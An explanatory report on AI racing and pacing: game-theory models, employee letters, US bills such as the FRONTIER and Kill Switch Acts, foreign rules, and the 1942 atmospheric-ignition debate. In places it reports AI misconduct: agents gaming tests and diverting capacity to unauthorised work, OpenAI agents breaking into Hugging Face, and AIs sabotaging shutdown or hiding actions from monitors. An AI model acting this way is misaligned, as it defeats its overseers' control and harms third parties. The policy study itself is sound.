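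In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the best AI gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, firms race. If it is high enough, constant racing is no longer stable, but pacing is. At intermediate levels both are stable, so firms can get stuck racing even though pacing would be at least as profitable. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new AI models until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

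These results are consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, because the two concern different kinds of information. Learning that a competitor is close behind encourages a company to cut corners, while learning that the competitor has slowed down makes it safer for the company to slow down too. In practice the two kinds are hard to separate, because an inspector who checks whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace will also find out how capable its models are.

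### Harm to outsiders

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits, so they may race at a level of danger that the public would reject. They would be more willing to slow down if they also counted everyone else's losses. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies this externality in a whole economy. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which use part of it for work nobody authorised, such as passing a test without doing the job the test was meant to measure. As the total diverted capacity grows, so does the chance of an event that destroys part of everyone's income.

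Each investor in Pinter's model allows for the possible loss but treats its probability as fixed, because one firm's capacity hardly changes it. As a result, investors can together build too much capacity. If all firms expand, they also bid up the wages of the people who work alongside AI. Useful work then earns less profit, and the agents divert more capacity from it.

In one numerical example, investors add capacity until another unit costs 0.200 and brings them a benefit of 0.200, but the benefit to society is only 0.141. A small coordinated cut in capacity therefore makes people better off, and welfare is highest with about 14 percent less capacity than the market would build. A firm that made the cut alone would give up its own profits and barely lower the risk.

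The result requires that agents already divert some capacity. Diversion also raises the risk of loss, which makes useful work less rewarding and causes more diversion, and the result requires each round of this feedback to be smaller than the one before. Pinter also gives a two-industry example with the opposite result. More AI in the factories that make devices makes software scarcer and more valuable, so software agents do more useful work and total diversion falls.

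The argument concerns the direction of the effect more than its size. Pinter took plausible values from frontier AI models, and their central estimates imply little diversion for now. The loss in Pinter's model is also a fraction of output, not human extinction. Pinter also finds that firms can gain by jointly moving some spending from computing capacity to checking what their agents do, which is closer to Amodei's idea of pacing than a simple cut would be.

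### The unilateralist's curse

Developers could take too much risk even if none of them wanted profit or power. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers people who all want the common good and can each act alone. If each relies on their own judgement, harmful actions happen too often, because only one person has to underestimate the harm and go ahead.

Suppose that five developers could each launch a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 percent. With ten developers, it would be 65 percent.

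This calculation assumes that the developers' mistakes are independent, but developers who use the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes. If they were always wrong together, the chance would be only 10 percent. Requiring three of the five to agree before anyone launches would lower the chance to below 1 percent if their mistakes were independent, but it would not protect against a mistake they all share.

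Requiring agreement also blocks good ideas. If the system were safe and each developer had a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, requiring all five to agree would stop it 41 percent of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record does not support a general rule against acting alone. But history is a weaker guide to extinction risk, because humanity survived all of its past mistakes.

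### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included senior executives. The programmer Willison (2026) reports that the statement had 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

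In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They warned that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories did not call for a pause, only for the ability to brake if necessary.

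The letter's signatories made no promises about their own companies' speed, which helps explain how people who disagree about the danger could sign the same text. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company but expected the need for pacing to arise "at some point in the future". Altman was a little more specific on a podcast, saying the industry might have to pace development to give society time to protect itself against new capabilities.

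### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misbehaving agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group might take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

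He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes have government supervisors who work inside them in a similar way.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with government help where the law requires it.
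- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed only to accepting the evaluators. Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", and Hassabis also expressed support. None of them accepted a limit on speed.

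Musk's support may amount to little. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would protect people from misuse, but it would not slow the process that worries Amodei most, in which companies use unreleased models to build better ones. It would also widen the gap between what each company has and what its competitors can see.

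By December, Amodei had published a follow-up that included his proposed waiting period and principles for legislation. The plan to use evaluators was the closest to being put into practice. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If so, Accenture has a large financial reason to keep Anthropic happy. The companies still had not agreed on a limit to how fast any of them could develop AI.

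thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's broader strategy. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's good practices because customers and job candidates reward them. He tells new employees to let the companies they rejected know which practice made them choose Anthropic. Thezvi accepts that this spreads good practices, but argues that Anthropic also pushes its competitors to build superintelligence sooner by racing towards it. In Amodei's own account a company can lead on safety from second place, which weakens the case for trying to stay first.

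### The cartel problem

A week before Amodei's essay, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the frontier companies to work together. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that a pace coordinated among the companies was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less.

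*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat a pacing agreement under the Sherman Act as a deal among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions, such as one for joint research, give only partial protection. A good motive may not help, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect public safety.

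Each company can still accept evaluators on its own, because doing so is not an agreement about output. Agreeing to limit speed is much riskier legally unless the government requires the limits or Congress creates an exemption. Amodei therefore prefers regulation that covers every American frontier company, including those that refuse to cooperate.

The American Conservative argues that regulation would create a cartel anyway. Anthropic can afford evaluators and compliance staff, while a new company may not be able to, and the rules could harm open models most. That depends on whom the rules cover. If they applied only to the most capable models, smaller companies could keep catching up, and the leaders would lose some of their advantage. If every developer had to pay the same costs, pacing would protect the companies that proposed it.

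### The Security Council

On September 23, Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, both said that their companies were prepared to slow down if safety required it. Altman said that OpenAI had already done so alone. He added that it did not matter whether people put the risk of catastrophe at 12 percent or 0.1 percent, because neither was "remotely acceptable".

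Altman asked for international standards for measuring AI's capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments to share warnings. Amodei suggested starting with agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Neither proposal would limit the speed of development, and nobody could enforce the two men's promises to slow down.

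Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped. He said the race "is the product of choices". Fudenberg and Koh's second model partly supports him, because at intermediate levels of danger the same companies could either race or pace. But no company in that model can move everyone from racing to pacing on its own.

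The day before the briefing, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that he rejected international regulation of AI. This was a serious obstacle because the employees' letter had asked his government to support an international effort.

### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

In Washington, opponents of an AI slowdown rely heavily on the argument that China would pull ahead. In The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, House Speaker Mike Johnson warns that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Representative Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for much technology policy, calls it extremely naive to expect China to copy American restraint.

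Whether they are right depends partly on the size of the lead. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten Western dominance. Lifland also thinks America is ahead, but that making AI safe will take far longer than the lead will last. Both could be correct. These are informed judgements, and comparing released models cannot establish the size of the lead because companies in both countries may have stronger unreleased ones.

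Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and China keeps its present pace. If American companies worked at half speed for a year, they would lose six months of their lead and still be two months ahead. If they stopped completely for a year, they would fall four months behind. Lifland estimates that the waiting period would mean a delay of three and a half to five months, which would fit within this lead. A pause of several years would put the United States behind unless China paused too.

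Representative Casar, who wants a pause and a treaty with China, argued in a speech reported by MeriTalk that an American pause would also slow China down, because "Chinese models currently get trained on American models." He was referring to distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation is a cheap way to catch up, but a developer needs other methods to overtake the model it copies.

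Anthropic's complaints about "industrial-scale distillation" give Casar's claim some support, since they suggest the company thinks such copying is common, but they do not show how much of China's progress depends on it. If Chinese companies could advance at three-quarters of their present speed without new American models, they could still take the lead during a long American pause.

Casar's argument also conflicts with Amodei's plan. Amodei wants to stop unauthorised distillation, protect models from theft and keep advanced chips from China, so that the United States can slow down without being overtaken. Without unauthorised distillation, Chinese companies would have to rely more on their own research, so a later American pause would slow them less. Chip controls, by contrast, limit how fast China can advance on its own.

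These conditions also make it harder to persuade China's government to accept an agreement. Alberto reports that Xi dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook", and that the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. China would have little reason to accept a slowdown designed to keep it in second place. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a leader that wants stable pacing may have to accept a smaller lead.

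*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a country's own interest. Supporters of racing assume a prisoner's dilemma, but the paper argues that they overestimate the prize and underestimate the added danger, and that racing makes the other side more likely to race. Casar similarly compares the race to a car heading for a cliff. The argument is strong if the greatest danger is losing control of AI, which would harm both countries, but weaker if it is a hostile government using controllable AI to dominate others.

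### Checking that the other side has slowed

The United States and China have reached a narrow understanding on AI before. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to slow its research or admit inspectors, and the "enforceable and verifiable treaty" that Casar wants would require much more than they agreed to then.

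If a treaty capped the computing power used for training, inspectors would need to know where each country kept its large stocks of AI chips and whether those chips were training a new model or serving customers. A data centre that uses hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide, but inspectors can't see from outside what its computers are doing. Better algorithms would let a country build stronger AI without exceeding the cap, and they are even harder to detect because a small team can develop them.

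Embedded evaluators could check these things from inside a company and see its unreleased models, which Fudenberg and Koh identify as an obstacle to pacing. But neither government is likely to welcome the other's inspectors into its best laboratories, where they might learn how to copy the models. Inspectors from a neutral body would reduce that fear, though both countries would still have to trust them with valuable secrets.

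Inspections would also have to be fast. Suppose a country could build a decisive lead in six months of secret work. If inspections took eight months to detect that work, the other side would have no time to respond, so its leaders would have reason to start racing before they had any evidence of cheating.

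## How governments and legislatures decide

A government can bind every company in its territory at once, so none has to fear that a less careful domestic competitor will carry on. As of December 2026, the United States had no federal law that did this for frontier models. President Trump had asked companies to cooperate, a few states had required them to disclose their safety plans, and members of Congress had proposed bills that would let officials stop a model.

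These rules and proposals differ most in what must happen before an official can act, and in who has to prove their case.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who must show what | Who can stop a model | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | Cyber abilities above a classified threshold | Companies may choose to show officials the model | Only the company | None |
| White House accord (voluntary) | A company signs | Companies show an auditor of their choice that controls work | Only the company | None |
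| California SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 operations in training | Companies publish safety plans and risk assessments | Only the company | $1 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | The Commerce Secretary must justify an order | The Commerce Secretary, for up to 90 days at a time | $10 million a day, and criminal charges if wilful |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A serious incident outside testing | The Homeland Security Secretary must determine that it happened | The Homeland Security Secretary | $20 million a day |
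| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | 10^25 operations for the pause, superhuman ability for the ban | Companies must win approval before deployment | A new federal department | 20 years in prison |
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10^25 operations in training | Companies must assess and reduce serious risks | The European Commission, within the EU | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

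### The White House

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, invites companies to give the government early access to their most capable models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a company may give officials access for up to 30 days before it shares a model with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking would not qualify even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

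The order's section on frontier models does not authorise any agency to require a licence or permit, though Congress could still require one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump rescinded on his first day back in office.

The September 29 accord has four layers, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. A company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor checks them again, and a board committee oversees the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it specifies no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both comply even if one used much easier tests. Basu (2026), in *Trump's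 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Two weeks before the accord, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to accept outside evaluators, so it added little to their commitments.

On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. If officials use the term for ordinary AI, a legislator who wants to ban superintelligence will need a different term.

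Trump's main reason for light rules is competition with China. When he called off the signing of an earlier draft of the June order, he said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to the newsletter post *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that he has also said strong regulation would bankrupt the industry, and has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". His conclusion follows if the danger is imaginary, because slowing down would then sacrifice growth for no benefit. But he had earlier said he favoured kill switches, so he may object less to a power to shut down a misbehaving model than to a general slowdown.

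### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out three tiers of duties. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Developers with at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years and revenue above $50 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. Those with at least $10 billion of spending and revenue above $5 billion must hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor that the Commerce Department licenses.

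The verifier judges whether the company has reduced its risks to an acceptable level. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines that level as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is much closer to Jones's planner than to the fixed limits that British regulators set for nuclear plants, because it sets no maximum level of risk. A verifier who expected AI to cure most major diseases could in good faith approve a model even if its chance of causing mass death were higher than any chemical plant would be allowed.

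If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or use inside the company. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding. The company can demand a hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order. A developer may therefore proceed unless an official makes the case against it, whereas strong versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on the developer.

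The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports this division of labour because private specialists know more about AI than the department does and the government would step in only in an emergency. The forum essay *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that this leaves a gap, since companies would have to report a loss of control even if it harmed nobody, but the government could restrict a model only once the danger was both catastrophic and imminent. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", so the Secretary probably could not stop a training project expected to produce an uncontrollable system in two years.

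*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* also points out that officials could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but never lower it, so dangerous models could fall outside the law as algorithms improve.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, cited the Hugging Face break-in when they announced their bill on July 23, but they had not written it in response. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that their draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

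The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose computing power cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to keep the ability to cut off users or shut a system down, and would have to report incidents within 15 days. Incidents would include an AI sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, pursuing goals its developer did not intend, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

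Once the Homeland Security Secretary determines that an incident has happened, the Secretary can order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request is treated as denied and the company can go to court.

The emergency power therefore applies after something has gone wrong, which would be too late for an existential catastrophe. The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from an internal test, so the company could argue that the bill doesn't cover the incident, even though the sponsors use it as their example. Officials would presumably answer that the test stopped being controlled when the agents attacked a real company.

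The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers models that a company uses only internally. Lieu and Moran's definition centers on technology that a company offers to others, so it is unclear whether it covers unreleased models. No American company can switch off copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

The fines in both bills are modest compared with Anthropic's revenue, which averaged about $180 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. The FRONTIER Act's largest daily fine for defying an emergency order would be about 5.5 percent of that, and the Kill Switch Act's would be about 11 percent. Executives would probably worry more about the FRONTIER Act's criminal charges.

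### A pause and a permanent ban

In March, Senator Sanders proposed halting the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards, in the U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). In September, he called for an outright ban on superintelligence, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to do so.

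He introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on September 23, and Representative Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the House bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Read literally, the bill would also stop a company from retraining a model to fix a dangerous fault.

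The pause would last until the department was ready, and a president who disliked the law could be slow to staff the department. Development would stay paused if officials did nothing, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would continue.

Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that only matched people as well as AI that surpassed them, wording that arguably banned existing products. The definition seems to have narrowed since then. The Standard describes the introduced House bill as covering AI that surpasses people in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, which could be a very large category now that AI does much of AI research.

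People who recklessly broke certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from the industry for ten years. In their summary, the sponsors also promise a "corporate death penalty". Some employees of frontier AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

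### States, Europe and China

California's disclosure law also requires companies to report serious incidents, but it allows a company that reveals a danger to release the model anyway. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Trahan's office describes Illinois' SB 315 as a closely related law. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

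The Trump administration wants to replace this patchwork. In December 2025 Trump signed an order titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the reason as the "inconsistent and costly" burden of varying state laws. The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

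Obernolte and Trahan's bill would give the industry much of what it wants here by stopping states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk. An earlier draft from June had a similar clause that could override all three state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In return, the country would get verifiers and emergency orders that California's law lacks, and state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. Supporters of regulation face the risk that a later administration might barely enforce the federal law while states could no longer fill the gap.

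The European Union has stronger powers on paper. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and a developer that disagrees must make the case. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand changes to a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. But the Commission cannot stop an American company from training or using a model in the United States.

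The Commission bases its fines on the previous year's revenue, which makes them small for a fast-growing company. For Anthropic, a 3 percent fine in 2026 would have been about $138 million, less than its daily sales by the third quarter. Losing the European market would cost the company far more.

China regulates the AI services that companies offer to the public more than the models they build. Under rules from 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must register its algorithm and pass a security assessment, and regulators can suspend the service. The rules exempt research on systems that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so as written they do little about a dangerous model that stays in the laboratory. China has also endorsed non-binding G20 principles, backed by the United States, that favour light regulation and discourage new regulatory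 agencies.

### September in Congress

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade spread widely online. Within days, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, Democratic Representative Ro Khanna called for a new regulator like those for aviation and nuclear power, and Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of Congress.

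Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the Wall Street Journal that most politicians had never heard from an actual researcher (story carried by Hindustan Times as *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*). But timing also helped Coxon, who spoke after a summer of AI break-ins and four days before Amodei asked for a slower pace. He changed how much attention politicians paid to AI risk more than he changed their ideas about it, since the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act were already waiting in committee.

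Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and David Sacks shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI and have ties to Anthropic staff. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Cruz still called the danger "scary stuff" and said he hoped for progress on a bill by the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would have government experts help test models for nuclear and biological dangers.

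None of this produced a law. When Congress returned on September 14, the House had four working days left before members went home to campaign, The Straits Times reported. The Senate's bipartisan bill had no published text. AI affects security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so no single committee was in charge. The House had sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Both parties were also divided. Luna wanted emergency action but her party's Speaker did not, and Democrats disagreed about whether to ban superintelligence or only require reports on catastrophic risk.

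### What the elections changed

Democrats won control of Congress in November and will take over in January 2027. Bills that have not passed expire with the old Congress, so the sponsors will have to introduce all three again. Lieu had wanted his bill to pass in 2026.

The new majority can decide which bills get hearings and votes and demand documents from companies. House Democrats had discussed a select committee on AI even before the election, which would make responsibility for AI less scattered. In early December, the Associated Press listed the leading proposals as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules. Members had not agreed whether a federal law should override state laws.

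Democrats still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto, which would take many Republican votes. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that they align their bills with the White House's legislative framework from March. That might win Trump over, but the framework goals listed by the Associated Press are child safety, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. A law covering only those goals could pass without limiting catastrophic risk.

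Nat Purser, whose organisation wants mandatory audits for frontier developers, saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. A compromise seems most likely on audits, incident reports and perhaps a kill switch, which have backers in both parties. The ban is much less likely to pass, though Representative Yassamin Ansari wants it at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". Voters had many reasons to choose Democrats, and those who cared about AI were often thinking of data centres, so the election result is not a mandate for any of the three bills.

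### What industry money buys

Industry groups spent tens of millions of dollars on the elections, according to the Wall Street Journal. They mostly backed candidates in one-sided races, and sometimes cancelled each other out by supporting opposing sides. Money spent on a candidate who would have won anyway may still make that person more willing to listen to the donors when later writing a law.

The best-documented case of technology leaders' access to policymakers comes from the White House. Trump was due to sign a broader version of his executive order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The requested period of early government access to frontier models fell from 90 days in the draft to 30 in the final order (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive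 order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). The calls may not have caused the cut, since Trump already disliked regulation, but the companies got the change they would have wanted.

Anthropic tends to favour stricter rules than its competitors. OpenAI publicly welcomes oversight, but the Journal adds that it and other companies have at times privately warned against rules they consider too burdensome. Lobbying against a law is also easier than lobbying for one, because a single hostile committee chair or a veto can stop a bill. Safety groups are spending too, though the largest effort the Associated Press mentions, a campaign by Irreplaceable modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, has a seven-figure budget.

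### Light rules or binding ones

Supporters of light rules say that regulation slows useful work. This objection is much stronger against the Sanders-Casar bill, which would stop research at many companies for an unknown period, than against the FRONTIER Act. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act. But the heaviest duties fall on developers that have spent at least $10 billion in three years. Even if verification cost such a company $100 million a year, that would be about 3 percent of its AI spending. Delay would be a greater burden, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't require developers to get permission before release.

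A better argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows how to write the rules. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework and found that its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods that do not exist. A verifier with poor tests could give a dangerous model official approval. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write the licensing rules for verifiers, which seems too short. Still, companies already release models based on their own immature tests. A law that required disclosure and outside access now, but set the passing standard later, would avoid much of this problem and give researchers a reason to develop better tests.

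Speaker Johnson's warning that hasty rules would lose the race with China applies very differently to the three bills. If the United States were eight months ahead, a 90-day suspension of every American developer would still leave a five-month lead. An open-ended pause could use up the whole lead, so Sanders also wants a treaty, which he compares to the nuclear agreements between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev.

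The main argument for binding rules is that voluntary ones fail when a company most wants to break them. No official can enforce the White House accord against a signatory that decides an audit is too slow. Purser adds that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. Voluntary cooperation is faster, and companies halted work quickly after the summer incidents, but each company chose how long to stop and what counted as fixed.

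A binding law also depends on the people who enforce it. Under either the FRONTIER Act or the Kill Switch Act, the power to stop a model would belong to a member of Trump's cabinet until January 2029, and the president thinks the danger is a hoax. A verifier could report an imminent catastrophe within 72 hours and the Secretary could decline to act. A president could also abuse an emergency order to punish a company he disliked. The FRONTIER Act guards against that fairly well by requiring written findings, putting the burden of proof on the government and allowing court review. It offers less protection against a Secretary who ignores a warning, although state attorneys general could opt to receive the verifiers' reports, which would make the warning harder to hide.

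## Earlier decisions to restrict dangerous research

Since the 1940s, physicists and biologists have had to decide whether to restrict dangerous research. Their decisions bear on two claims that recur in the debate over AI laws. Biologists have held back promising work several times, which counts against the claim that nobody can hold back a useful technology. Experts have also sometimes misjudged both how large a risk was and how much risk other people would accept. This counts against the claim that the people who build a technology understand its dangers best and so should decide when it is safe.

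### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer and a group of American physicists were studying how to build nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that a bomb would produce heat unprecedented on Earth. Nitrogen nuclei in the air might fuse and release energy, which would make more nuclei fuse until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, about this concern.

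The answer depended on whether the heated air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, made an early calculation. In a 1991 interview, reprinted in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), he recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and quickly convincing Teller.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller argument in a classified report in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nuclei fused very easily and that each reaction released as much energy as possible. Even then, the air always lost energy faster than it gained it. The smallest ratio of loss to gain was about 1.6. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment Horgan published, puts the temperature at which this occurred at tens of billions of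 degrees, compared with tens of millions at the centre of the Sun. No bomb then planned could heat enough air that much. But the report ended by recommending further work, because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

### "Three in a million"

A much-repeated estimate of the risk comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. According to Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

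Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced this number. The 1946 report gives no probability and no results from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and that it was far too large. Soon after the war, according to Time, Bethe had told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and in the 1970s he wrote that it was "simply impossible". The figure has also changed in retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure.

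Kent still thinks Compton probably gave Buck the three-in-a-million figure, since he never corrected her. If so, the figure was the most risk one official would accept, not an estimate of the actual risk. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton also told Buck that Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of humanity, which is hard to reconcile with accepting any such risk.

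The physicists never paused the project, and they were right about the physics. Another group repeated the calculation in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and reached essentially the same conclusion. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory found that a runaway reaction in the ocean would require a bomb of 20 million megatons and 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the ocean actually contains.

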